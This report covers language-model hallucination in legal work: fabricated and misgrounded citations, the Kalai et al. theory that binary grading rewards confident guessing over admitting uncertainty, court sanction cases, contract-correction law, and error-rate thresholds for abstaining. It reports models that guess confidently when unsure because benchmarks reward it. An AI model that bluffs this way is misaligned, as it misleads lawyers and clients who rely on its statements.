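# Hallucination-Resistant Language Models for Contracts and Legal Reasoning

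## What counts as a hallucination in legal work, and why models produce them

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Lawyers, companies and people who represent themselves in court use language models to review contracts, draft clauses and answer legal questions. The output usually reads well, which makes its errors hard to notice. A model may cite a court decision that doesn't exist, describe a contract term that isn't in the contract, or cite a real decision for a point the court never settled. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. A hallucination-resistant system is designed to make them less often, for instance by searching a legal database before it answers, or by declining to answer when it finds nothing.

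OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a confident answer that is not true. Law needs a slightly wider definition, because a true statement can still carry a citation that does not support it. In this report, a hallucination is model output stated as fact that is either false or unsupported by its claimed source.

### How a language model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't look anything up. Once the text contains two plausible party names with a "v." between them, a volume number and a page number are likely to follow, whether or not the case exists.

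*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, describes the two stages in which developers build these models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text that ends at a fixed cutoff date. If a legislature amends a statute after that date, the model has only the old version unless someone supplies the new one. Fine-tuning then trains the model to follow instructions and be helpful. It also makes the model tend to agree with the user, so a lawyer who asks for authority to support a mistaken proposition may get it.

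### What a lawyer relies on

A contract consists of numbered clauses, each of which creates a right, a duty or a limit. This one is invented:

> 9.2 The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the Fees paid in the twelve months before the claim, except for losses caused by a breach of Clause 7 (Confidentiality).

"Supplier", "Agreement" and "Fees" are defined terms, capitalised words to which the contract gives a fixed meaning, usually in a list near the front. The words from "except" onwards are a carve-out, an exception written into the clause. Suppose the customer paid $200,000 in fees last year and the supplier then leaked its data, at a cost of $3 million. The carve-out in Clause 9.2 determines which of those two figures limits the customer's claim.

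Cases work differently. In the United States and other common-law countries, courts follow earlier decisions, so lawyers argue by pointing to them. They do it with a citation, which is an address. This one is also invented:

> *Harrow v. Pell Freight Co.*, 1204 F.3d 311, 318 (9th Cir. 2014)

The citation starts with the names of the parties, followed by the volume (1204), the series of printed reports (the third series of the Federal Reporter) and the page where the decision begins (311). The number 318 is the pincite, the exact page where the cited material appears. The court and the year are in brackets. The real series stopped at volume 999, so readers can tell that *Harrow* is not a real case.

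A lawyer looks to a case for its holding, the legal point that the court decided and for which others can cite it. Suppose the court in *Harrow* held that a cap on liability does not protect a supplier that broke the contract on purpose. The opinion will also contain the facts, the losing side's arguments, side remarks and perhaps a dissent, none of which carries the same weight. The pincite lets a judge see quickly which part the lawyer is relying on. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) recounts that a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer in 2024 that it would disregard case citations without pincites.

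### The kinds of error

The table shows how a model could get the invented clause and the invented case wrong if both were real.

| Kind of error | With Clause 9.2 | With *Harrow* |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: the thing itself does not exist | "Clause 9.4 gives the Customer a 5% credit", in a contract with no Clause 9.4 | A quotation that appears nowhere in the opinion |
| Misgrounding: the source is real but does not support the statement | "Clause 9.2 caps both parties' liability", when it caps only the Supplier's | *Harrow* as authority that courts never enforce caps between businesses |
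| Omission: something in the source is missing | "Liability stops at twelve months' Fees", with no word of the confidentiality carve-out | "Under *Harrow*, a supplier cannot rely on a cap", without the condition that the breach was deliberate |
| Outdated or inapplicable law | Advice that the cap is valid under a statute that the legislature has since repealed | *Harrow* as current law after a higher court has overruled it |

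Omission fits the definition of hallucination less neatly than the other errors do, because every summary leaves something out. An omission becomes a hallucination when it makes the remaining statement false. For example, "liability stops at twelve months' Fees" is false for the customer whose data leaked.

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors that judges and opposing lawyers had caught in court filings. In a Nevada case, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. Both are fabrications, even though the second cites a real case. In Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on what a plaintiff must prove about defamatory words. This is misgrounding, because the case exists but does not discuss that subject. Some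 errors fall between fabrication and misgrounding, such as another Pennsylvania filing that joined the name of one case to the database number of a different one.

A model can also misground a claim when it has the authoritative text. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) singles out these errors, in which the model misstates the holding or reads it too broadly.

Inapplicable law is probably the hardest kind of hallucination for a layperson to spot, because checking the source reveals no error. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes that evaluators ask whether the law licenses each claim in its context. It gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A federal rule sets that deadline for ordinary civil appeals, but the period is 60 days when a federal agency is a party.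 An answer of "yes, 30 days" would correctly quote a genuine, relevant rule and still be wrong for this person.

### Why models produce false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training data were true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version for the journal *Nature*, develops the argument further.

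A program can avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or by reciting its training text word for word. But pretraining is meant to produce a model whose output has the same statistical distribution as the language it learned from, and the argument concerns models that come close to that.

The central step compares writing with a simpler task. Imagine a test in which half the items are true texts from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random, and the job is to mark each one valid or invalid. Any language model can sit this test. One takes the probability that the model assigns to a text and marks the text valid if the probability exceeds a set threshold. The theorem then ties the model's mistakes on the test to the errors in what it writes:

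> err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The symbols mean the following.

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, meaning plausible texts with at least one falsehood. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that a text the model generates belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong, with 1/|E| as the threshold.
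- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between how often the model generates a text from that group and how often the training distribution does.

Suppose a model misjudges 10% of the test items, there is one valid text for every hundred erroneous ones, and δ is 0.02. Then at least 17% of what the model generates is false (0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.17).

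The factor of two comes from both kinds of mistake on the test. The first is rating a falsehood too highly. Falsehoods make up half the test and are all equally likely, so each accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it, but the model generates an overrated one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The second is rating true texts too low. These texts are twice as probable in the training distribution as on the test, and a model with a small δ must generate low-rated texts about as often as they occur in training. Each true low-rated text has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. The rest of the low-rated output consists of errors.

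The bound is therefore informative when δ is small and wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, and one about a case citation, with its volume, series and page, has vastly more. A question such as whether a court affirmed or reversed has very few, so this version of the bound is weak for it.

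Spelling and grammar follow patterns that models can learn, so models rarely get them wrong. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of hallucination after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is used to estimate how many are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a sample consists of things seen only once, about a fifth of what comes next will be new. For a new birthday, the model has only the general form of a date to go on. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong because those appear many times in the data.

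### Why the guessing survives further training

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to say when it doesn't know the answer, and it has reduced hallucination a good deal. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by answering. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave only partial credit.

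Results from two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but few law firms would choose it, because it gave wrong answers more than three times as often.

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who judged by accuracy alone would drop the safeguard. When the questions stated how much credit declining would earn, the safeguard raised every model's score. These results are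 good evidence about which behaviour each scoring scheme rewards, but weaker evidence about why any particular model guesses, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two schemes and compare them.

### How far the argument carries over to law

Case law looks like the kind of material on which the theorem predicts hallucination. Smith's *The Web of Law* reports a study of nearly four million American precedents, which the legal publisher LexisNexis carried out at his request. A small number of cases receive most of the citations, and later courts rarely or never cite the vast majority. A model's training data will mention landmark decisions thousands of times, while an ordinary appellate ruling may appear only in its own text. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists questions that researchers have used to test models, such as whether a case exists, who wrote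 the opinion and what its central holding is, and reports that models hallucinate less about more prominent cases, which is consistent with the theorem.

Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, however. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited famous cases, with a median of over 500 later citations, but still got around 25% of their citations wrong. The GPT-4o models of mid-2024 cited much more obscure cases, yet the best of them got only 1.23% wrong. The rate then rose again, to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures count only cases that do not exist or whose name and number do not match, so they exclude misgrounding.

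Kalai and colleagues face the same difficulty with academic references. Authors, journals and libraries all repeat the details of a publication, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models are well known for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a plain database of titles. That seems a reasonable explanation for the GPT-3.5 result too.

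For contracts, the rare-fact account explains even less. The contract under review is usually private and new to the model, but the user pastes the whole text into the prompt. A model that then overlooks a carve-out has failed to use information in its prompt. The closest parallel in Kalai and colleagues' work is letter counting. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", even though the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, counted correctly. Such errors should become less common as models improve, and searching outside sources may not help.

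### Why "resistant" and not "free"

Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a model that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem still holds for this model but doesn't require it to hallucinate, because the model no longer imitates the distribution of ordinary text and so has a large δ. A legal version that cited only cases it had found in a database would never invent one, though it could still misstate what a case decided.

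A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but it becomes less useful when it withholds answers it would have got right. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on questions about rarely mentioned facts. With no special instruction, the model answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were false. With explicit permission to say "I don't know", it answered 29%, and 22% of those answers were false, but it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

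Even with search, a model that learned to guess may do so when it finds nothing decisive. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered evaluation of commercial legal research tools, all of which searched legal sources before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free.

A measured hallucination rate depends on the database used to check the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) tested four systems, including Amazon's Nova Lite and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, on 100 questions of Ukrainian law. When checked against a sparse citation database, 15% to 21% of the systems' citations looked invented. When the same answers were checked against a fuller database, the rate was about 1% or less, because the fuller database contained 1,173 of the 1,177 distinct citations, including many that the sparse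 one lacked. Even a rate near zero shows only that nearly all the citations exist, not that they support the sentences that cite them.

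## What fabricated content costs and who bears the cost

Almost all the public evidence on what legal hallucinations cost comes from lawsuits, because courts publish their decisions while companies keep their contracts private. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000 in June 2023. Appeals courts still quote his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

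### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. He had found 979 cases by late January 2026. By 23 November he had found 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. *Commit or Abstain?* analyzes the database as of 19 October, when it held 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), the errors included misgrounding, which a lawyer cannot catch just by checking that a case exists.

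With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The count therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention. A separate British tracker, which also includes suspected cases, reached 100 cases on 28 October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

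The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts. He may be right about the models, but the evidence is thin. In Liu and colleagues' test of ChatGPT, the error rate rose again in the newest versions tested, which were from late 2025. Recent quarters may also look low because courts take time to rule on filings and Charlotin takes time to find the rulings.

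The kind of error may be changing too. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that fabrications are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). These are harder to spot than an invented case.

A count of cases also gives no error rate, because it lacks a denominator. Sobel, Liu and Park, in *A Typology of Typos* (2026), looked for an error rate in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations after chatbots arrived. One reason they give is that people often miscite cases too, so a modest number of machine errors could go unnoticed among ordinary typing mistakes. Their data also stop before 2026, which accounts for more than half the matters in Charlotin's October total.

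### Who files them

Most of the cases in the database involve people who represent themselves, although Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 of the database's American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices in those cases, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's in 31%. Over the same period, the database held 160 American cases involving people without lawyers.

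These figures do not show that small firms are more careless than large ones. Small firms make up much of the American legal profession, and Pfefferkorn did not compare their share of the errors with their share of all filings. She suggests small firms have less time and support staff for checking.

Only 34 of the 114 decisions identified the software. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw products in six and Lexis products in three. Westlaw and Lexis are the main paid legal databases, so some of these lawyers had used tools made for legal research and still filed errors.

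### From a warning to a lost case

Most of these decisions cost the person who filed the error very little. Of the 50 decisions on Charlotin's list for 13 to 26 January 2026, about 30 ended with a warning or no penalty, and only four with an order to pay money. The cases that reach the news are the expensive ones, and different people bear the costs in them.

In an Oregon dispute over a family winery, the client lost the most. Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for control of the business and $12 million. Over five months, her lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The judge set the fine using a formula that a state appeals court had recently developed, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* gives the rate as $500 for each fake citation and $1,000 for each fake quotation, which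 brings the fine to $15,500.

The judge ordered the two lawyers to pay $94,704.38 towards the brothers' legal costs, much more than the fine. The local lawyer, who had failed to take a meaningful part in the case, owed 15% of that amount, as Law360 reports in *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). The fine and costs came to about $110,000. The judge also dismissed the claim with prejudice, so Couvrette cannot bring it again unless she wins an appeal. He held her partly responsible because the brothers said she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself and her lawyers offered no evidence against this, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The value of the lost claim is unknown because no court decided whether she was right.

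The lawyers' response made the outcome worse. After their opponents pointed out the errors, the lead lawyer removed the false material and refiled the brief. The judge called this an attempted cover-up. NWSidebar reports that in another Oregon case, a firm promptly admitted filing two fake citations and took steps that satisfied the court.

*Whiting v. City of Athens* began with lawsuits over a fireworks show in Tennessee. A federal appeals court found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs for three appeals. In March 2026 it fined each of the two lawyers $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs. The fees came to more than $30,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The lawyers refused to tell the court whether they had used AI, so it remains unproven that AI produced the fake citations.

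Judge Bush's opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) also describes harm that a fine doesn't measure. The court had to check every citation itself, and the city had to spend time and money on appeals that should have been simple. Bush added that judges could no longer rely on anything the two lawyers wrote, which harmed the lawyers' clients. He chose the amount of the fine partly because smaller fines had plainly failed to stop such filings.

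A client can also lose a lawyer in the middle of a case. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a Mississippi fee dispute after finding that both had used AI to argue it, as Amir reports in *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* (2026). An Alabama court disqualified a lawyer and his firm, suspended the lawyer from practising there for three months and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in fees. UIC Law Library describes an Illinois case in which a large firm's brief for the Chicago Housing Authority misrepresented the law 14 times. The court ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500.

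Both sides in a Québec arbitration had to start again because of fabricated material that neither had written. A clinic had claimed millions from a public health body, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), and the two had taken the dispute to arbitration, in which the parties appoint a private decision-maker in place of a judge. The arbitrator ruled for the health body in August 2025 and cited court decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (Law360, 2026) reports that a judge annulled the award in April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. The judge's reasoning, according to Daily Jus, was that the parties had agreed that a particular person would decide their dispute, and he had in effect handed part of that job to a machine. The health body lost its victory through no fault of its own.

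In *Payne v. State* (2026), fabricated citations ended up in a court order. Hannah Payne, sentenced in Georgia to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to write her brief opposing the request and to draft an order for the judge to sign, and did not check the citations. The judge refused a new trial in September 2025, in an order with at least nine citations that were nonexistent or did not support the point. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled the order, told the trial judge to write a new one without help from either side, and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. It did not decide whether Payne's appeal had merit, so she and her victim's family had to wait longer for an answer.

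### Why a signed contract is harder to correct

The Georgia court could cancel a faulty order once it found the error, but a signed contract usually binds both sides even if neither noticed what was in it. Lawyers call this the duty to read, though the only consequence of not reading is being bound by what you signed. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court applied the rule to a café owner who had signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print. The small print excluded all warranties, and the court held her to it.

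A court may still correct a document that fails to record what the parties agreed. This is called reformation in American law and rectification in English law. It does not change the agreement itself, so a party who merely regrets the deal cannot use it.

A mutual mistake, which English lawyers usually call a common mistake, is one that both sides share. If both were wrong about what the document said, a court can correct it to match their agreement. American courts usually require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one of "more likely than not". English courts apply the ordinary standard but expect convincing proof, because a signed document is itself strong evidence of what the parties meant.

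A unilateral mistake, which only one side makes, is harder to correct because the other side may have wanted what the document says. Courts generally rewrite the document only if the other side knew about the mistake and kept quiet, or did something else that makes it unfair to hold the mistaken party to the text. In England, a party that deliberately avoids finding out about the mistake is treated as knowing about it.

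A careless party can sometimes still have a contract corrected. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, someone who failed to read a document can still have it reformed unless the failure amounted to bad faith or unfair dealing. Some American courts are stricter. In the English case *FSHC Group Holdings v GLAS Trust* (2019), a company needed to supply one missing piece of security for a loan. Its lawyers had it join two existing agreements, which provided the security but also placed heavy extra duties on the company. Neither side had noticed or intended the extra duties, and the court removed them.

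### An invented cap, two years later

In a variation on the supplier contract with Clause 9.2, the companies never agreed to the cap. The customer's lawyer gives a model a summary of the agreed terms and asks for a full contract. The model adds a clause that limits the supplier's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months, with no carve-out for breaches of confidentiality. The clause reads like an ordinary one, and both companies sign.

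Two years later the supplier leaks the customer's data, which costs the customer $3 million. The customer had paid $200,000 in fees over the previous year. The supplier's lawyer finds the cap and offers $200,000. Whether the customer recovers the remaining $2.8 million depends on what it can prove about the negotiations.

| What the evidence shows | Likely result | Customer recovers |
|---|---|---|
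| Both sides had agreed that the supplier would pay for data leaks in full, and neither noticed the cap | The court removes the cap | $3 million |
| The supplier noticed the cap, realised it was a mistake and said nothing | The court removes the cap | $3 million |
| The supplier noticed the cap and honestly took it for an offer | The cap stands | $200,000 |
| The parties never discussed liability | The cap stands, because there is no earlier agreement to restore | $200,000 |

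The case in the third row is a serious risk when the customer's own lawyer supplied the draft. Customers accept caps, often in return for a lower price, so a supplier that reads one in the customer's draft has little reason to suspect an error. The case in the fourth row may be more common. A short summary of terms often covers price, dates and services and leaves the rest to the lawyers, so there is no agreement to compare with what the model adds on other subjects.

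A court can sometimes fix an obvious slip by interpreting the contract, for example where a clause says "the Buyer" but plainly means "the Seller". Interpretation would not fix the invented cap, because the cap makes perfect sense as written. Fluent wording makes a model's errors hard to notice before signing and hard to correct afterwards.

Cancelling the contract, another remedy for some mistakes, would not help much either. The customer has already had two years of service and wants to enforce the supplier's promise to protect its data. Other people may also have relied on the text. If an investor read the cap before buying the supplier, a court may refuse to remove it, because reformation generally does not override the rights of people who paid in good faith.

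### Why court filings cannot measure contract errors

No published court decision appears to depend on a contract term that a language model invented, but this is weak evidence that such terms are rare, because contracts get less scrutiny than briefs. An opponent has good reason to attack a brief and usually does so within weeks, and then a judge reads it. Errors still get through, as happened with the order in *Payne*. Both sides to a contract want to finish the deal, and they may never reread most of the contract after signing it.

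A wrong clause matters only when an event it covers occurs. Suppose a model puts a mistaken liability cap into 1,000 contracts, and only 20 of them ever produce a loss above the cap. The parties to the other 980 will never have reason to find the error. If the customer in each of the 20 loses $2.8 million, the total is $56 million, an average of $56,000 across all 1,000 contracts.

Few of those 20 disputes would become public. Companies often settle privately, and many commercial contracts require confidential arbitration. A judge who decided one might never learn that a model wrote the clause, because the law of mistake depends on what the parties intended and knew. Researchers therefore have to measure contract errors by giving models contracts and checking the output.

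### Passing the loss to a lawyer, an insurer or a vendor

A client who loses money because of a lawyer's error can sue the lawyer for malpractice. Lawyers must verify what they sign or send out, whatever tool produced it, so blaming the model is a poor defence. Proving that the error caused the loss is harder. If Couvrette sued her lawyers, for instance, she would normally have to show that she would have won the winery case, and they would point to the judge's finding that she shared the blame.

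What the customer can recover from its lawyer for the invented cap depends on whether the supplier would have signed if the lawyer had deleted it. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the Supreme Court of California required clients in business deals to show that they would more likely than not have done better without the lawyer's mistake. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), English courts can instead award a share of the loss in proportion to the lost chance. If there was a 40% chance that the supplier would have signed without the cap, the customer would recover nothing under the Californian rule and about $1.12 million under the English one.

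The deadline for suing the lawyer may also pass. In New York, a client generally has three years from the error, not from its discovery. A customer who finds the cap after two years has one year left, unless the lawyer has kept working on the same matter.

Lawyers' professional liability insurance covers negligent mistakes but commonly excludes fines and sanctions. Under such a policy, the lawyers in *Whiting* would have to pay their $15,000 fines themselves. Some insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies that rules out claims arising from almost any use of AI. A firm with such a clause could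 be uninsured for a claim over the invented cap.

The company that made the model is usually well protected against claims by its users. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told individual users not to treat output as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Under that limit, a lawyer who paid $20 a month for the service could claim at most $240 for a loss of $2.8 million. Companies that buy legal software can negotiate better terms, but their contracts often include a similar cap.

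Contract terms do not bind third parties who never accepted them. In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over the conduct of a woman who had settled a claim with the insurer. Her lawyer had told her she could not reopen the case, so she used ChatGPT to draft and file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices. Nippon says responding cost it about $300,000 in legal fees. It accuses OpenAI of abuse of process, interference with the settlement and practising law without a licence, according to ComplexDiscovery, and OpenAI calls the complaint meritless.

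## How low the error rate must be, and how to show that it is

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task, and that a lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". It does not say what error rate would be low enough. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found a similar gap in the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts. They tell lawyers to understand a tool's limits, but the error rates lawyers would need to do so mostly do not exist. For now, a firm has to choose its own target error rate and run its own test.

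### How small errors add up

A lawyer who reviews a contract relies on many separate findings. CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts with expert annotations, covers 41 types of clause, such as liability caps and renewal terms. Suppose a model reports on all 41 and each finding has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 41 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 41 times, or 66%, so about 34% of contracts will contain at least one error. In general, if each of n items is wrong with probability p:

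> chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To keep the chance of at least one wrong finding in a 41-item contract review down to 5%, the error rate per item must be about 0.125%, or one wrong finding in 800. Even then, a firm that reviews 100 contracts should expect errors in about five of the reviews.

The claim-level rate is the share of individual statements that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such statement. The same system could have a claim-level rate of 1% and an answer-level rate of 34%, so a buyer needs to know which rate a vendor is quoting.

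The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one finding doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real errors tend to cluster. If a model misreads the definition of "Fees", for example, it may get every clause that uses the word wrong. With clustering, the same number of errors affects fewer contracts. At a 1% claim-level error rate and 41 findings per contract, the share of contracts with an error could be as low as 1%, if every affected contract has all 41 findings wrong, or as high as 41%, if no contract has more than one error.

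Published results give a rough test of the formula. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports on a GPT-5 system that answered 149 questions about the European Union's data protection law. Its answers averaged 17.9 claims each, with a claim-level rate of 1.5%. The formula gives an answer-level rate of about 24%, and the actual rate was 20.1%. For questions on a civil code, with 7.5 claims per answer and a claim-level rate of 1.2%, the formula gives 8.7% and the actual rate was 8.3%.

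The match on data protection is less close than it looks. The 1.5% seems to be an average of each answer's rate, which gives short answers as much weight as long ones. The 30 faulty answers contained 51 hallucinated claims, about 1.9% of all the claims, and at 1.9% the formula gives 29%. Fifteen answers had two or more hallucinated claims, about twice as many as independent errors would produce, partly because some answers were much longer than others. The formula therefore overstated the risk for this system, but not by enough to make a 1% claim-level rate acceptable for a long contract.

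### When a system should answer

The target of 0.125% applies to findings that a lawyer relies on without checking. A system can get closer to this target by abstaining, which means passing doubtful items to a person. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Suppose a wrong answer costs k times as much as an unnecessary review, which is a review of an answer that was right all along. If c is the probability that the answer is right, answering costs k(1 − c) on average and sending it to a person costs c. Answering is cheaper when:

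> k(1 − c) < c, which means c > k / (k + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad (k = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 83% for k = 5 and 91% for k = 10. Counting the time spent on every review, including the necessary ones, changes the threshold to 1 − 1/k, which is 80% for k = 5 and 90% for k = 10, so the choice of method matters little when k is large.

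Kalai and colleagues derive the same rule from a way of grading tests. They propose that a test should state a confidence target t, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability c, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if c exceeds t. The penalty corresponds to k. It is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (their 2025 paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 for 90%.

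According to *Commit or Abstain?*, nobody seems to have measured k for legal research, and the paper uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. Its October 2026 experiment asked mostly inexpensive models to pick a cited case's holding from a list that sometimes lacked the right one. At k = 1, one cheap model alone did nearly as well as anything else. At k = 5, the best policy always combined two models and sent some questions to a person. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

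For contracts, k may be far higher than 10. In the earlier example of a mistaken liability cap in 1,000 contracts, the average loss was $56,000 per contract. If a lawyer can check the clause for $100, k is 560, and the system should leave the clause to the lawyer unless its answer is more than 99.8% likely to be right. A firm that accepts a finding only when the chance of error is below 0.125% acts as if k were 799. The 5% target for a whole contract is therefore less strict than it first appears.

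The value of k also depends on who bears the loss from a wrong answer. A vendor whose terms cap its liability loses little and has reason to make its system answer often. *Commit or Abstain?* argues that the lawyer or firm should choose the threshold, which seems right, since they and their clients bear most of the loss. The rule works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

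### Errors that a lookup can catch

Some errors are much easier to remove than others, so they should not all have the same target. A simple program can check whether a case is in a database, whether a quotation appears word for word in the opinion, and whether the contract has a Clause 9.4. These checks need no legal judgement and cost so little that a firm can run them on every item. Gaps in the database cause false alarms, but a person can check the flagged items. A near-zero rate of invented cases and altered quotations is therefore a realistic target.

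A lookup can't settle whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it, or whether a summary of a clause is fair. A second model or a human reader can reduce such errors but not eliminate them. Omissions are even harder to catch. Williams points out that the output doesn't show what is missing, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. He cites a New York judge who called filings that ignore controlling appellate decisions a major problem with AI-generated work.

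*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) provides some evidence of the difference. Yadav and Gurugubelli had a small model, Gemma 4, extract clauses from 120 contracts and then debate each result with itself in several roles, one of which searched the contract again. The number of invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but the number of real clauses with wrong content fell only from 642 to 641. They attribute this to every role relying on the same underlying model, with the same assumptions about what such clauses usually say. This was a single run, scored by an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

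### Near zero, or as good as a lawyer?

People who work with vulnerable clients tend to want an error rate near zero. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that New Jersey's public defender office explored language models and found hallucinations, incomplete output and trouble with legal nuance. It calls such failure rates unacceptable in work where a misstated precedent can affect the outcome of a case. It also cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

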